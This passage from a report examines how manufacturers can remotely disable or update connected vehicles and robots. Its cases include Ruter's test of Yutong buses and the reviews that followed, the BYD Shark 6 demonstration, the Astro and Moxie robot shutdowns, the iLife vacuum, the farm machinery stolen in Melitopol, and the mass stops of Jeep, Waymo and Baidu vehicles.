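Much of this disagreement disappears if "control" means driving. Ruter agrees that nobody can operate the buses remotely, but warns that they could be disabled, which takes far less than steering them through traffic. Supercar Blondie's *Norwegian city buys 300 Chinese electric buses before making startling discovery* quotes a similar warning from Arild Tjomsland, a cybersecurity adviser. He lists stopping the bus, turning it off, and sending it an update that destroys technology it needs to run, but not steering it. Movia also appears to accept the distinction. Its fact note,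 which the Copenhagen city government, Københavns Kommune, published in November 2025, states that the Norwegian study showed that a manufacturer could in principle deactivate a Chinese bus remotely.

Yutong and Ruter still disagree about the battery. Yutong's list of disconnected systems covers steering, propulsion and brakes but not the battery. The telematics unit may be connected to the battery's controller but not the motor's, in which case Yutong's statement would be literally true and Yutong could still stop the bus. But if updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostics, as Yutong says, it is hard to see how it could use its access to do so. Both accounts of that access could be right if Yutong can only read data from the battery system, but Ruter's conclusion that Yutong could stop the bus would then be wrong. Neither side has published the technical detail that would settle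 this.

Ruter and Yutong also describe the approval of updates differently. Ruter wrote that the bus can receive updates autonomously and that the manufacturer has direct access to each vehicle. Yutong says the operator has to agree first. Both can be true if Yutong's staff are required to get approval but the bus would accept an update without it. An honest vendor would follow that procedure, but it would not stop an intruder who had broken into the update system, or a vendor acting under a government's orders. Engineers could check by sending an unapproved update to a test bus and seeing whether the bus refused it. Ruter does not mention such a test in its published accounts.

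### How Ruter protects its buses

Ruter's simplest remedy is to remove the SIM card. According to Bus-News' *Norway Ruter Examines Cybersecurity Risks in Chinese Electric Buses*, this immediately cuts off the manufacturer's access because the Yutong bus's systems are only loosely integrated and a single route connects its critical functions to the outside world. Removing the card also ends remote diagnostics and wireless security updates, so someone has to visit each bus to install new software.

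Ruter seems to be keeping removal of the cards as a reserve measure for an emergency, although Supercar Blondie reported that it had already removed them. Ruter's account from June 2026 describes equipment that monitors and delays signals on their way to the bus, which would be unnecessary if the bus had no connection.

Ruter is also developing firewalls to give it local control. These could be stricter than the firewall in a home router, for example by letting fault reports out and blocking every incoming message that Ruter hasn't approved. This is practical because the bus has only one route to the outside.

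Ruter delays incoming signals that it intends to let through, so that its staff can learn what an update contains before the bus receives it. Even if they can't fully understand the code, the delay could give Ruter time to install the update on one bus and wait a few days before updating the others, instead of every bus updating at once. How much the staff can learn from the file itself depends on whether they can read it, and Ruter has not explained how they examine it.

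These measures protect the connection, so they can't remove anything harmful that was already in the bus when it was delivered. Samferdselsdepartementet warns that weaknesses in vehicle software are hard to find, and cites the national security authority's warning that someone can hide a backdoor in a digital component for later use. Hidden code set to act on a certain date would need no outside signal.

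Ruter compares the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car. The remedies may get harder to apply as manufacturers add driver assistance and, later, self-driving, because more of the bus will depend on connected systems and operators will find it harder to cut the link without losing functions they need. The experts behind the test therefore want Norway to set requirements before the next generation of buses arrives. The ministry has asked the roads administration to study technical safeguards, but wrote in August 2026 that it still knew too little to judge which would work.

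Ruter planned tests on more vehicles for 2026 and is writing stricter security requirements into its tenders. Viseth (2026), in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*, reported in August that Ruter also wants to buy more European buses. Ruter has postponed its zero-emission target by three years because of poor roads, and the delay may give it more time to find European models. But according to Ruter's own findings, a European bus with OTA updates would need the same kind of protection as a Yutong.

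### Reviews in Denmark, Britain and Australia

Ruter's results prompted reviews in several other countries. The published material from these reviews is mostly about documents and procedures, and none of it describes a test like the one in the mine.

Movia had 469 Chinese-made electric buses on its routes when the Danish review began, including 262 from Yutong, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. The Danish authorities had not told Movia of any case of anyone deactivating a bus. According to Movia's note in the Copenhagen papers, the national agency for civil security rated the general threat of cyber-espionage against transport as very high but knew of no specific threat of surveillance or spying from Chinese electric buses.

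On 16 September 2026 Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY. According to Movia, it contained no documented evidence that Chinese buses pose a greater cybersecurity risk than other buses. EY recorded 100% documented alignment for Yutong on software updates. EconoTimes reports that EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. The score therefore means that Yutong's paperwork met the criteria. It doesn't show whether the telematics unit can reach the battery, which Yutong and Ruter disagree about.

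EY also observed that remote diagnostics and updates help to maintain buses but make operators more dependent on manufacturers and other suppliers. Movia plans to seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and the reporting of security incidents. Eleven days after the release, Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, reported that Movia would tighten security in response to the Norwegian test. Even if Chinese buses are no worse than others, all of them may need better protection. Movia also has a financial reason not to exclude Chinese manufacturers. It estimated in August 2025 that choosing European-made electric buses in future tenders would cost an extra 13 million to 26 million kroner a year.

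Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, responded within days of the Norwegian news. routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) quotes the dealer as saying that over-the-air updates are not available on British vehicles. Under a procedure that Pelican introduced earlier in 2025, its staff update each bus in person after the operator gives written permission.

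Members of both houses of Parliament pressed the government for its own findings. In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, a speaker said the country had around 700 Yutong electric buses, and the minister replied that officials were examining the reports from Norway, according to Westminster Brief. Two weeks later, the Labour MP Euan Stainbank cited a media report that an investigation by the transport department and the National Cyber Security Centre suggested these buses had technology to disable them remotely, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). In March the government refused to disclose anything until it had updated the Transport Committee, the MPs who oversee the department.

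That update came in a letter from the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander. The letter is dated 22 May, and the Transport Committee published it on 3 June, according to Parliament's official record, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Alexander wrote that just over 600 of about 30,000 buses in England, or 2%, were Yutongs. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, had found that their update procedures met the government's security expectations. Those procedures require staff to install updates in a workshop or garage, not remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), which summarises and quotes the letter. Alexander concluded that the risk was under control, and mentioned that Britain had recently adopted two UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity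 and software updates.

One of her figures must be wrong. Guido Fawkes' *Transport Secretary Flunks Basic Maths in Letter on British Buses* (2026) points out that she described about 8% of the 30,000 buses as electric but put the number of electric buses at 5,000. Eight per cent of 30,000 is 2,400. Yutongs make up 2% of all buses either way, but they make up 12% of the electric fleet if it has 5,000 buses and 25% if it has 2,400. Their share of the electric fleet matters more as cities replace diesel buses.

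Even if staff must install updates in a workshop, someone might still be able to stop a bus remotely, because a remote command needs no new software. Yutong says that operators in Europe can log in and set a bus's cabin temperature remotely, so at least some of its buses accept remote commands. Pelican also advises worried operators to unplug the SIM card, which implies that British buses have a mobile link. The workshop rule blocks the easiest way to change which commands a bus accepts, but ruling out a remote stop would require examining the commands it already accepts over that link.

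Australia's best-documented review is in Canberra, where the public operator, Transport Canberra, runs 102 Yutong buses. After the Norwegian test, it contacted Yutong's local distributor. In a written answer in late 2025, the territory's transport minister, Chris Steel, said the distributor had replied that the model at issue in Europe was not sold in Australia (ACT Legislative Assembly, *Sovereign control of Yutong buses*, 2025). Steel added that nobody had ever enabled over-the-air updates on Canberra's Yutong buses, and that Transport Canberra installs new software itself in a controlled environment.

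Transport Canberra opened a second investigation after British media reported that British officials had found a "kill switch", according to Nothling and Frost in *Transport Canberra launches investigation into cybersecurity risks in Chinese-built electric buses*. The first investigation had found no vulnerabilities, Supercar Blondie's *Australia launches investigation into Chinese electric bus fleet* reported, and the buses stayed in service during the second. There was good reason for a second investigation, because the information about models came from a company that sells the buses, and someone with enough access can turn on a function that is switched off.

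Singapore goes further than any of these. Staff update its public electric buses by cable at the depot, and only after the Land Transport Authority has checked the purpose of the update and approved it. In the Ministry of Transport's *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026), the acting minister, Jeffrey Siow, told parliament that the manufacturers had given assurances that they could not send remote commands, and that the authority would verify this with independent technical assessments. He also said that over-the-air updates are necessary to fix software flaws promptly, and that the authority was studying how to adopt them safely.

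### A demonstration on a BYD pickup

Tests on cars are similarly hard to interpret. In September 2026 the Australian television programme Four Corners showed a security expert interfering with a Shark 6, a pickup made by the Chinese company BYD. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), published a week later, explains that the programme had asked the researchers to simulate a manufacturer's remote access and show how someone could abuse it. They were not trying to break in from outside.

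They began in July with a Shark 6 that they owned and had fully updated. First they removed its SIM card, so that nothing they did could affect BYD's servers, and connected the car to the internet through their own mobile hotspot. They used a publicly known technique to gain low-level access to the head unit, the computer behind the central screen, and installed their own software on it. This required physical access to the car, but afterwards they could control the software remotely. They did not disclose which technique they used, because it also works on some other manufacturers' cars and an abusive partner could use it to listen through a car's microphone or track its location.

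For the most dramatic scenes, in which the lights went off and the wipers started, the team connected a small computer to the wiring that carries messages between the car's electronic controllers. The computer imitated a controller that an attacker had already taken over. Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026) reports BYD's objection that the "hacker" had tapped into the wiring. That is accurate for the lights and wipers, as Fortify Labs says. The objection does not apply to the rest of the demonstration, most of which ran through the software on the head unit.

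The demonstration showed that even limited access to a head unit is useful to an abuser, but it did not show that someone could reach the lights or the motor from there. The head unit's security rules, and a layer of software that separates it from more sensitive systems, kept the team from accessing the cameras. The team did not try to break through that layer, and a manufacturer that can replace the car's software might not need to.

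Ruter found a link from a manufacturer to a bus's power controls but reported no attempt to stop the bus through it. Fortify Labs produced visible effects on a vehicle using access it had provided itself. Neither project showed a vehicle stopping in response to a command from its manufacturer's servers. An outside team could show this only with the manufacturer's cooperation or by breaking into its systems.

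Fortify Labs stressed that its warning applies to manufacturers everywhere, and said ransomware, in which criminals lock a system and demand payment, is an overlooked danger for connected vehicles. Zurvas (2026), in *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims*, criticised the programme for examining only Chinese-built electric vehicles when every country's carmakers face the same problems. He also reported that BYD Australia had confirmed a fix for the head unit's flaw and would send it out as an OTA update.

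## Cases in which vendors disabled machines

Vendors have gone further than the bus and car tests did. Amazon and the American start-up Embodied each announced that robots they had sold would stop working. A robot vacuum in a private home and farm machinery stolen from a dealer also stopped working, but without any announcement. Most of the evidence for each of these two cases comes from one person.

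### Amazon's security robot

Amazon launched Astro for Business, a wheeled security robot for small and medium-sized companies, in November 2023. It patrolled preset routes, filmed through a periscope camera and could map up to 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres). Prices started at $2,350, and the optional subscriptions cost up to $179 a month in total, according to GeekWire. The most expensive subscription, at $99, let human agents connect to the robot remotely to investigate an incident.

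On 3 July 2024, Amazon emailed customers that its Astro for Business robots would stop working on 25 September. The shutdown applied to every unit, but the company declined to say how many customers it affected. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Amazon to wind down its Astro for Business security robot* (2024), Amazon said it wanted to speed up its work on the home version of Astro, which it had introduced in 2021. It didn't blame a fault or a security problem. Lindo St. Angel, the vice president responsible, told staff that the company should put its resources into home robotics.

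Amazon promised to refund the full price of each robot and any unused subscription fees, and added a $300 credit towards a replacement. It also stopped charging for the main subscription on the day of the email, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon shelves business version of its Astro security robot* (2024). The compensation was generous, since customers had used a robot for up to ten months and paid only the subscription fees for that time.

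Customers who had bought Amazon's Astro for Business could not choose to keep a working robot. Amazon offered no official way to convert it into a home Astro. The company invited them to buy the home version for $1,600 and offered to pay for recycling the old machine. Home Astro owners who used the same subscription for security patrols also lost that service, although their robots continued to work.

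Amazon did not explain how it would disable the robots, but the shutdown probably involved an instruction to each robot as well as the end of a service. Its email told customers that on 25 September the robot would no longer function and that their personal data "will be deleted from the device". Switching off a server would not erase files on a robot in someone's shop. The robot has to carry out an instruction to delete them, which could arrive on the day or earlier in an update. Amazon was also still supporting the home Astro, so it had not stopped running services for robots of this kind.

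This is the best documented of the four cases because Amazon announced the date and effect of the shutdown in writing. Later accounts have confused the details. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* dated the announcement to September and described a robot that roamed people's homes, which suggests that Amazon had shut down the household model.

### The end of Moxie's cloud service

In 2020, Embodied released Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children aged five to ten. It was 15 inches (38 cm) tall and had an animated face. Moxie could tell jokes and play Simon Says, but many children mainly talked with it. It used speech recognition to follow what a child said, face recognition to judge the child's emotions, and a large language model to compose its replies. The model ran in the cloud, so every conversation cost Embodied money.

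In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, blamed a key investor for failing at the last minute to provide expected funding. The company warned that service for its Moxie robot would probably end within days. Parents posted videos of crying children saying goodbye to the robot, and some customers demanded refunds. Pirjanian said others offered to pay much higher subscriptions, proposed releasing the technology to the public, or suggested buying the company.

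Around Christmas, Pirjanian announced that a group of former Embodied engineers was writing OpenMoxie, a program that would run on the owner's computer and replace the company's servers. In the statement quoted by OSnews, Pirjanian promised only Moxie's "basic functionality" and said the option might suit "technically inclined individuals".

Embodied gave the details in a later letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*. It would switch off its servers by 30 January. Before then, owners had to connect the robot to Wi-Fi, let it install a last over-the-air update, which could take up to an hour, and restart it. They also had to install and configure OpenMoxie. The company warned that a Moxie lacking either the update or OpenMoxie would stop working once the servers closed. It no longer had support staff, so it directed owners with questions to a Reddit group and a TikTok video.

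The letter offered software but no money, disclaimed any warranty that the result would be secure, and ruled out further patches from Embodied. If someone later found a flaw like the one researchers found in the Unitree robots, volunteers would have to fix it. Parents who could set up a home server might keep the robot talking, but those who missed the emails or left Moxie in a cupboard over the winter could lose the use of it.

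Embodied's last update made its robots less dependent on the company, so owners would not always be safer if vendors lost the power to change their robots. Embodied had to release the update while it still had engineers and running servers. OSnews praised the company for doing this without any legal obligation or financial incentive, which also means that owners of the next failed company's robot can't count on the same treatment.

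### Stopping a machine and withdrawing a service

A vendor can send a stop command to a machine that has everything it needs to run, or it can withdraw a service that the machine depends on, such as the language model that composed Moxie's replies. The owner may see no difference, since the robot does nothing in either case. But if the vendor disappears, a robot that stops only on command will keep running, while Moxie would stop unless someone kept paying for its servers.

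Stop commands and cloud shutdowns also call for different protections. Blocking a robot's internet connection keeps out a stop command but can't preserve a cloud service. Requiring an outside body to approve fleet-wide commands might have delayed the instruction Amazon probably sent to its security robots. It would not have kept Moxie working, because Embodied did not need to send a command to disable it. Moxie's owners needed either someone to pay for the servers or software that could replace them.

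A third design combines the two. A vendor can program a machine to stop by itself when it has gone too long without contact. If *t* is the time since the machine last reached the vendor's servers and *L* is a limit set in its software, the machine runs only while

*t* ≤ *L*.

The machine stops without anyone having to send it a signal that day. This is useful against thieves, who could otherwise avoid a remote lock by disconnecting the aerial. But the machine will also stop if its owner blocks its telemetry or the vendor goes bankrupt.

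In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the repair company iFixit and other groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to look into "software tethering", the practice of making hardware depend on outside software. According to Popular Science, they wanted companies to guarantee a minimum period of support and to keep a product's main functions working without an internet connection. The magazine judged the second demand hard or impossible to meet for AI devices like Moxie. OpenMoxie suggests that it can be met at least partly if the vendor prepares for it, though parents must first install a program on a computer.

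Courts have given customers little help in the cases the magazine describes. When Spotify announced that it would cut off Car Thing, a small device for playing its music in cars, owners filed a class action claiming that the company had sold them a product that would soon be obsolete. They later dropped the suit, so the court did not rule on whether a vendor may cut off a device it has sold.

### The iLife vacuum that stopped in one home

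The case of the iLife A11, a $300 robot vacuum, is harder to classify. An engineer named Harishankar monitored his vacuum's network traffic and saw it constantly sending logs and telemetry to the manufacturer without his consent. He blocked the telemetry servers on his home network but left the software update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while and then would not turn on.

Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum after engineer blocks* recounts that Harishankar then sent the vacuum to a service centre, where technicians switched it on and found nothing wrong. It ran for a few days at his home and failed again. This happened several times, until the centre refused to take the vacuum because it was out of warranty and he took it apart.

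He gained full control of the vacuum's computer through a debugging interface that had no password. In the log, he found a command timestamped at the moment the vacuum had stopped. When he reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, it worked. He concluded that someone or something had sent a remote "kill command", and he wrote that it could have been intentional punishment or an automatic rule. In a less cautious line from his blog, quoted by corbet on a social network for Linux developers, he wrote that the manufacturer had used its power "against me for blocking their data collection".

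The repair is better evidence than the timestamp. The timing could be a coincidence, but if undoing a software change makes a dead vacuum work again, the change probably stopped it. Undoing the change would not have fixed a worn battery or a broken circuit board. However, the repair does not show where the change came from.

iLife could have sent the command. The vacuum could still reach the update servers, so the manufacturer had a possible way in. But it is hard to believe that an employee noticed the same vacuum after each visit to the service centre and disabled it by hand. The repeated failures after a few days look more like an automatic rule. That rule could run on iLife's servers, which would notice that reports had stopped and send a command. It could also run on the vacuum and shut it down after a set time without contact, like the time limit described above. In that case the log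 entry would record an action by the vacuum's own software, and nobody would have sent a remote command at all.

A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, suggested the time-limit explanation. This is a guess, but it fits the facts Harishankar reported. At the service centre, technicians reset the software and connected the vacuum to an open network, so it could reach every server. At home it lost contact with the telemetry servers again. Tom's Hardware combines the two explanations when it writes that the vacuum was "bricked remotely because it couldn't communicate with the manufacturer's servers".

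After a reset, the owner could test whether the shutdowns came from a rule in the vacuum or from iLife's servers by blocking all of the vacuum's internet access, including to the update servers, and waiting a week or two. If it still shut down, the rule would have to be in the vacuum. If it kept running, iLife's servers would be the more likely source. Harishankar did eventually run the vacuum entirely offline, but only after modifying it with his own hardware and scripts, so its continued operation doesn't show which was the cause. A recording of the network traffic at the moment of failure would also help, but the published account does not mention one.

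A reader replying to corbet objected that the accusation of retaliation depends on interpreting a single log line. The reader also distrusted the blog post because it seemed partly AI-written, but acknowledged that its author had answered questions about it on Hacker News. iLife does not appear to have replied publicly. The Tom's Hardware article contains no response from the company, and one of the site's readers complained that the site should have asked for one.

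The same reader suggested that a manufacturer might not want a robot to run without telemetry because it may need the data to check that the robot is operating safely, since it could be liable if the robot hurt someone. Another reader replied that the vacuum could store this data on board without sending it. If safety was the reason, iLife handled it badly, because it gave the owner no warning and the service centre did not know to look for a blocked connection.

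A rule of either kind could shut down any A11 whose owner blocked the same servers, although Harishankar's is the only published case. Tom's Hardware says other brands may disable machines in the same way, because many use similar hardware, but it doesn't give another example.

Owners' comments suggest that vacuums vary widely in how well they work offline. One person in the Hacker News discussion said they had used a Roomba for several years without ever connecting it to the internet. An Ecovacs owner wrote in a reply to corbet that, without a connection, pressing the start button began either vacuuming or mopping at random.

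Several people in both discussions recommended Valetudo, free software that lets some vacuum models run without the manufacturer's cloud. Like OpenMoxie, it replaces the vendor's service with one in the owner's home, but owners can install it while the vendor's service is still running. Installation can be laborious. One user converted a second-hand Roborock in a little under two hours, after taking it completely apart.

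### Farm machinery stolen in Melitopol

Remote locks can also protect an owner. Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a dealer for the American manufacturer John Deere, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Some machines went to a nearby village, and others went more than 700 miles (1,100 km) to Chechnya, in southern Russia.

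CNN withheld the name of its source, a contact in Melitopol, for the person's safety. The contact said that when the harvesters reached Chechnya, the thieves could not turn them on because someone had locked them remotely. Satellite positioning had traced the equipment to the village of Zakhan Yurt. If the position reports came over a live connection, at least one machine could still communicate after crossing a front line and entering another country.

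DW found some support for this account. Agrotek had written about the thefts on Facebook, listing Deere harvesters and machines from the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad among the losses. Väderstad replied that the machines had been locked remotely to stop them from working, which is the closest thing to confirmation from a manufacturer. Deere had not answered questions from The Drive (2022) by publication.

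Reports differ on who locked the machines. Farm Equipment (2022) credited the dealership, while Entrepreneur's headline, "John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops", credited Deere. Both relied on CNN's report, which did not say who had locked them. The Drive pointed out this omission and noted that Deere can control various functions of its machines wirelessly.

The machines may have been locked without a separate decision for each one. DW reported that the equipment had geofencing, a virtual boundary that software can use to detect when a machine leaves its permitted area. Such a system could lock a machine automatically or alert a person who then sends the command. DW also wrote that someone had activated the anti-theft devices remotely, which better fits a person sending the command.

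If a dealer can lock machines without the manufacturer's involvement, intruders have many more accounts to target than those at Deere's headquarters. A Russian soldier who captured a dealer's office might also find a computer still logged in and use it to unlock the machines.

The number of locked machines is also uncertain. The figure of 27 counts everything taken from the dealership. CNN wrote that the thieves could not use any of it, but its source spoke specifically about the harvesters that reached Chechnya. A photo caption in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) states that only some of the equipment was disabled, although the article suggests that all of it was.

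The lock did not bring the machines back. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to help them bypass the lock, and could still sell the harvesters for parts. The early reports do not establish whether the consultants succeeded. DW noted that some American farmers had already got around other Deere software restrictions by using pirated Ukrainian versions of the company's software to repair their own tractors.

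Those farmers had a long-running dispute with Deere, whose licence does not allow owners or independent mechanics to modify the software. The Drive observed that a lock that stopped an occupying army was far more popular than one that stopped a farmer from fixing a tractor. But some critics argued that a manufacturer could use the same technology to disable a vehicle for any reason, according to DW. In Melitopol the lock presumably served the dealer who owned the machines, whereas customers who had bought Astro and Moxie robots lost the use of them.

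| Motive | Case | Who decided | How the machine stopped | Machines affected | Notice | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Farm machinery from Melitopol, 2022 | Dealer or manufacturer; accounts differ | Remote anti-theft lock | Some or all of 27 | None reported | Owner could track the machines, but no recovery reported | One unnamed contact, plus Väderstad's comment |
| Business closure (product line dropped) | Astro for Business, 2024 | Amazon | Probably an instruction to each robot | Every unit; total not disclosed | 12 weeks | Full refund and $300 credit | Amazon's email and public statements |
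| Business closure (company out of money) | Moxie, 2024–2025 | Embodied, after losing its funding | Loss of the cloud service | Every unit not converted to OpenMoxie | Days at first, then until 30 January at the latest | Software for a home computer, without support | Embodied's own letter and statements |
| Enforcement against the owner (alleged) | iLife A11, 2025 | iLife or an automatic rule | Remote command or a rule in the vacuum | One known | None | Owner repaired it himself | One owner's account of a log entry and a repair |

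## Failed updates and outages that stopped many machines at once

Because no vendor would stop its whole fleet as a test, the closest evidence comes from accidents. A faulty update or a failed server can affect as many machines as a deliberate command. Three large accidents happened within six months. In October 2025 a bad update cut the power of Jeep hybrids. In December a blackout in San Francisco overloaded the remote staff who help Waymo's robotaxis. In March 2026 Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, probably because they had lost contact with the company's servers.

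### A Jeep update that cut drive power

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep released an over-the-air update for its 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update was meant for Uconnect, the system behind the central screen, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. Owners who installed it soon reported error messages and sudden losses of power while driving. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* describes cars that stopped, displayed an instruction to shift into park, and then would not shift back into drive. Some engines shut down on the highway.

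The best account of the cause is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the form in which Jeep's maker, FCA US, notified the American road-safety regulator. The update could leave communication between the telematics module and the hybrid drive's processor incomplete, and the processor could then reset itself. If it did so while the car was moving, the car lost drive power without warning. FCA used its update records to identify 24,238 Wranglers and estimated that all of them had the defect. As of 15 October, it knew of no crashes or injuries.

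In the dispute about Oslo's buses, Yutong maintains that its telematics unit has no physical connection to propulsion. The Jeep's telematics module had a path to the drive system, and a mistake in its software was enough to stop the car. The Jeep case doesn't show how Yutong wires its buses, but it does mean that a maker's label for an update, such as "infotainment" or "diagnostics", is poor evidence of what the update can stop.

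FCA opened its investigation on 14 October, four days after the release. On the same day the regulator phoned to report more than 200 complaints, and its Canadian counterpart emailed about seven more. FCA already had 111 requests for customer help, 69 field reports and 55 other service records, the earliest dated 10 October, the day of the release.

By 17 October FCA had taken interim action against the power losses by updating what it called the "backend policy", apparently a change on its own servers. It was still working on a permanent repair and did not plan to start writing to owners until late November. The remote link that caused the trouble therefore also helped with the recovery, but only because the cars could still connect.

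### Waymo's cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city.

During the blackout, the cars had power and their software worked as Waymo had designed it to. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a request to a remote worker, who confirms that it has made the safest choice. These requests spiked during the blackout, and the resulting backlog left some cars stopped in the road, waiting for an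 answer.

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each worker answers one request a minute. If a car needs help once in every 60 minutes of driving, the fleet sends about 13 requests a minute and hardly anyone waits. Now let the need rise to once every 20 minutes. With all 800 cars moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer. Cars join the queue until the number still driving, D, sends only as many requests as the staff can handle:

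D ÷ 20 = 20, so D = 400.

Tripling the need for help is enough to leave half the fleet standing still, even though no car has broken down. Each request then takes about 20 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats some figures that Waymo gave the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or almost two per car. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops. The city took the other 4% to mean that people had to retrieve a car as many as 64 times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later counted at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars.

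A few of these stops got in the way of emergency crews. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third car before more units could get in. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city stressed that most of that day's extra emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis, and that its records were never designed to measure the robotaxis' effect.

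Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and directed the fleet to pull over and park. Although the company had a good reason for the order and wanted it to go smoothly, the city received more reports of stalled or obstructive cars between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time that day. Some of those reports may have come in late. Stanford CIS pointed out that robotaxis were also blocking one another, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if they handle each car as a separate case.

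Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update that gives cars information about power outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it had also trained more hotline staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote worker supports. Without the second number, outsiders can't estimate how large an emergency the staff could handle.

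### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had its largest driverless operation in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving calls about cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic officer who said 100 or more cars had stopped. A later commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), estimated 80 to 100. Many of the cars had stopped on the city's ring roads.

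Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before being rescued by traffic police. Another pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and it took more than 20 calls to customer service before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

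The cause is less certain than in the other two cases. Police preliminarily blamed a "system failure", and the city's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of an investigation. By early September Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The commentary by 数智研究社 states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud and stopped where they were, as their safety rules required. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought a fault in cloud communication or in the software might have triggered a "safe stop".

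The only evidence from inside the company is a passenger's account that a customer-service agent blamed a network fault. That account and the simultaneous stop make a lost connection the most likely explanation. A faulty update, a mistaken command or a deliberate one could have looked the same to someone on the ring road, although nobody has published any sign of sabotage. Only Baidu and the investigators have the server records that might show the cause.

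Restoring the service took far longer than clearing the roads. Baidu suspended it across Wuhan the next day. In April, national regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits and ordered local authorities to inspect their road tests, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). They finished an industry-wide review in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported. Passengers in Wuhan could book cars again in early August, but only in a few outlying districts, and in one of them users waited a long time without getting a car.

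In August Baidu also changed the risk notice in its app. Passengers who order a ride now accept network failures, interrupted communications and hacking as known risks, though the drivers who ran into the stationary cars had not agreed to these risks.

### What a machine does when the link fails

Every connected robot needs a rule for what to do when it loses its connection. It can stop where it is, move to a safer place and then stop, or keep operating on its own sensors and software. The choice hardly matters for a vacuum, but for a car in the middle lane of an expressway, stopping where it is can be among the worst options.

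Engineers call the response to a serious fault a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*. If one car's sensor fails, stopping with the hazard lights on is usually safer than driving on when the car can't detect its surroundings. But when a hundred cars stop this way in the same minute, they block the roads that tow trucks, repair staff and ambulances need. Axios gave the example of an earthquake, which could cut communications and make clear roads more urgent at the same time.

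The rule also affects security. If a robot stops when it loses contact, an attacker can stop it without a signing key or a forged command. Flooding the vendor's servers or attacking the mobile network could be enough. A robot that keeps working without a connection resists this kind of attack, but its vendor can't stop it remotely if it becomes dangerous while offline. The usual compromise is to let the robot operate without remote help until it reaches a safe place, where it waits.

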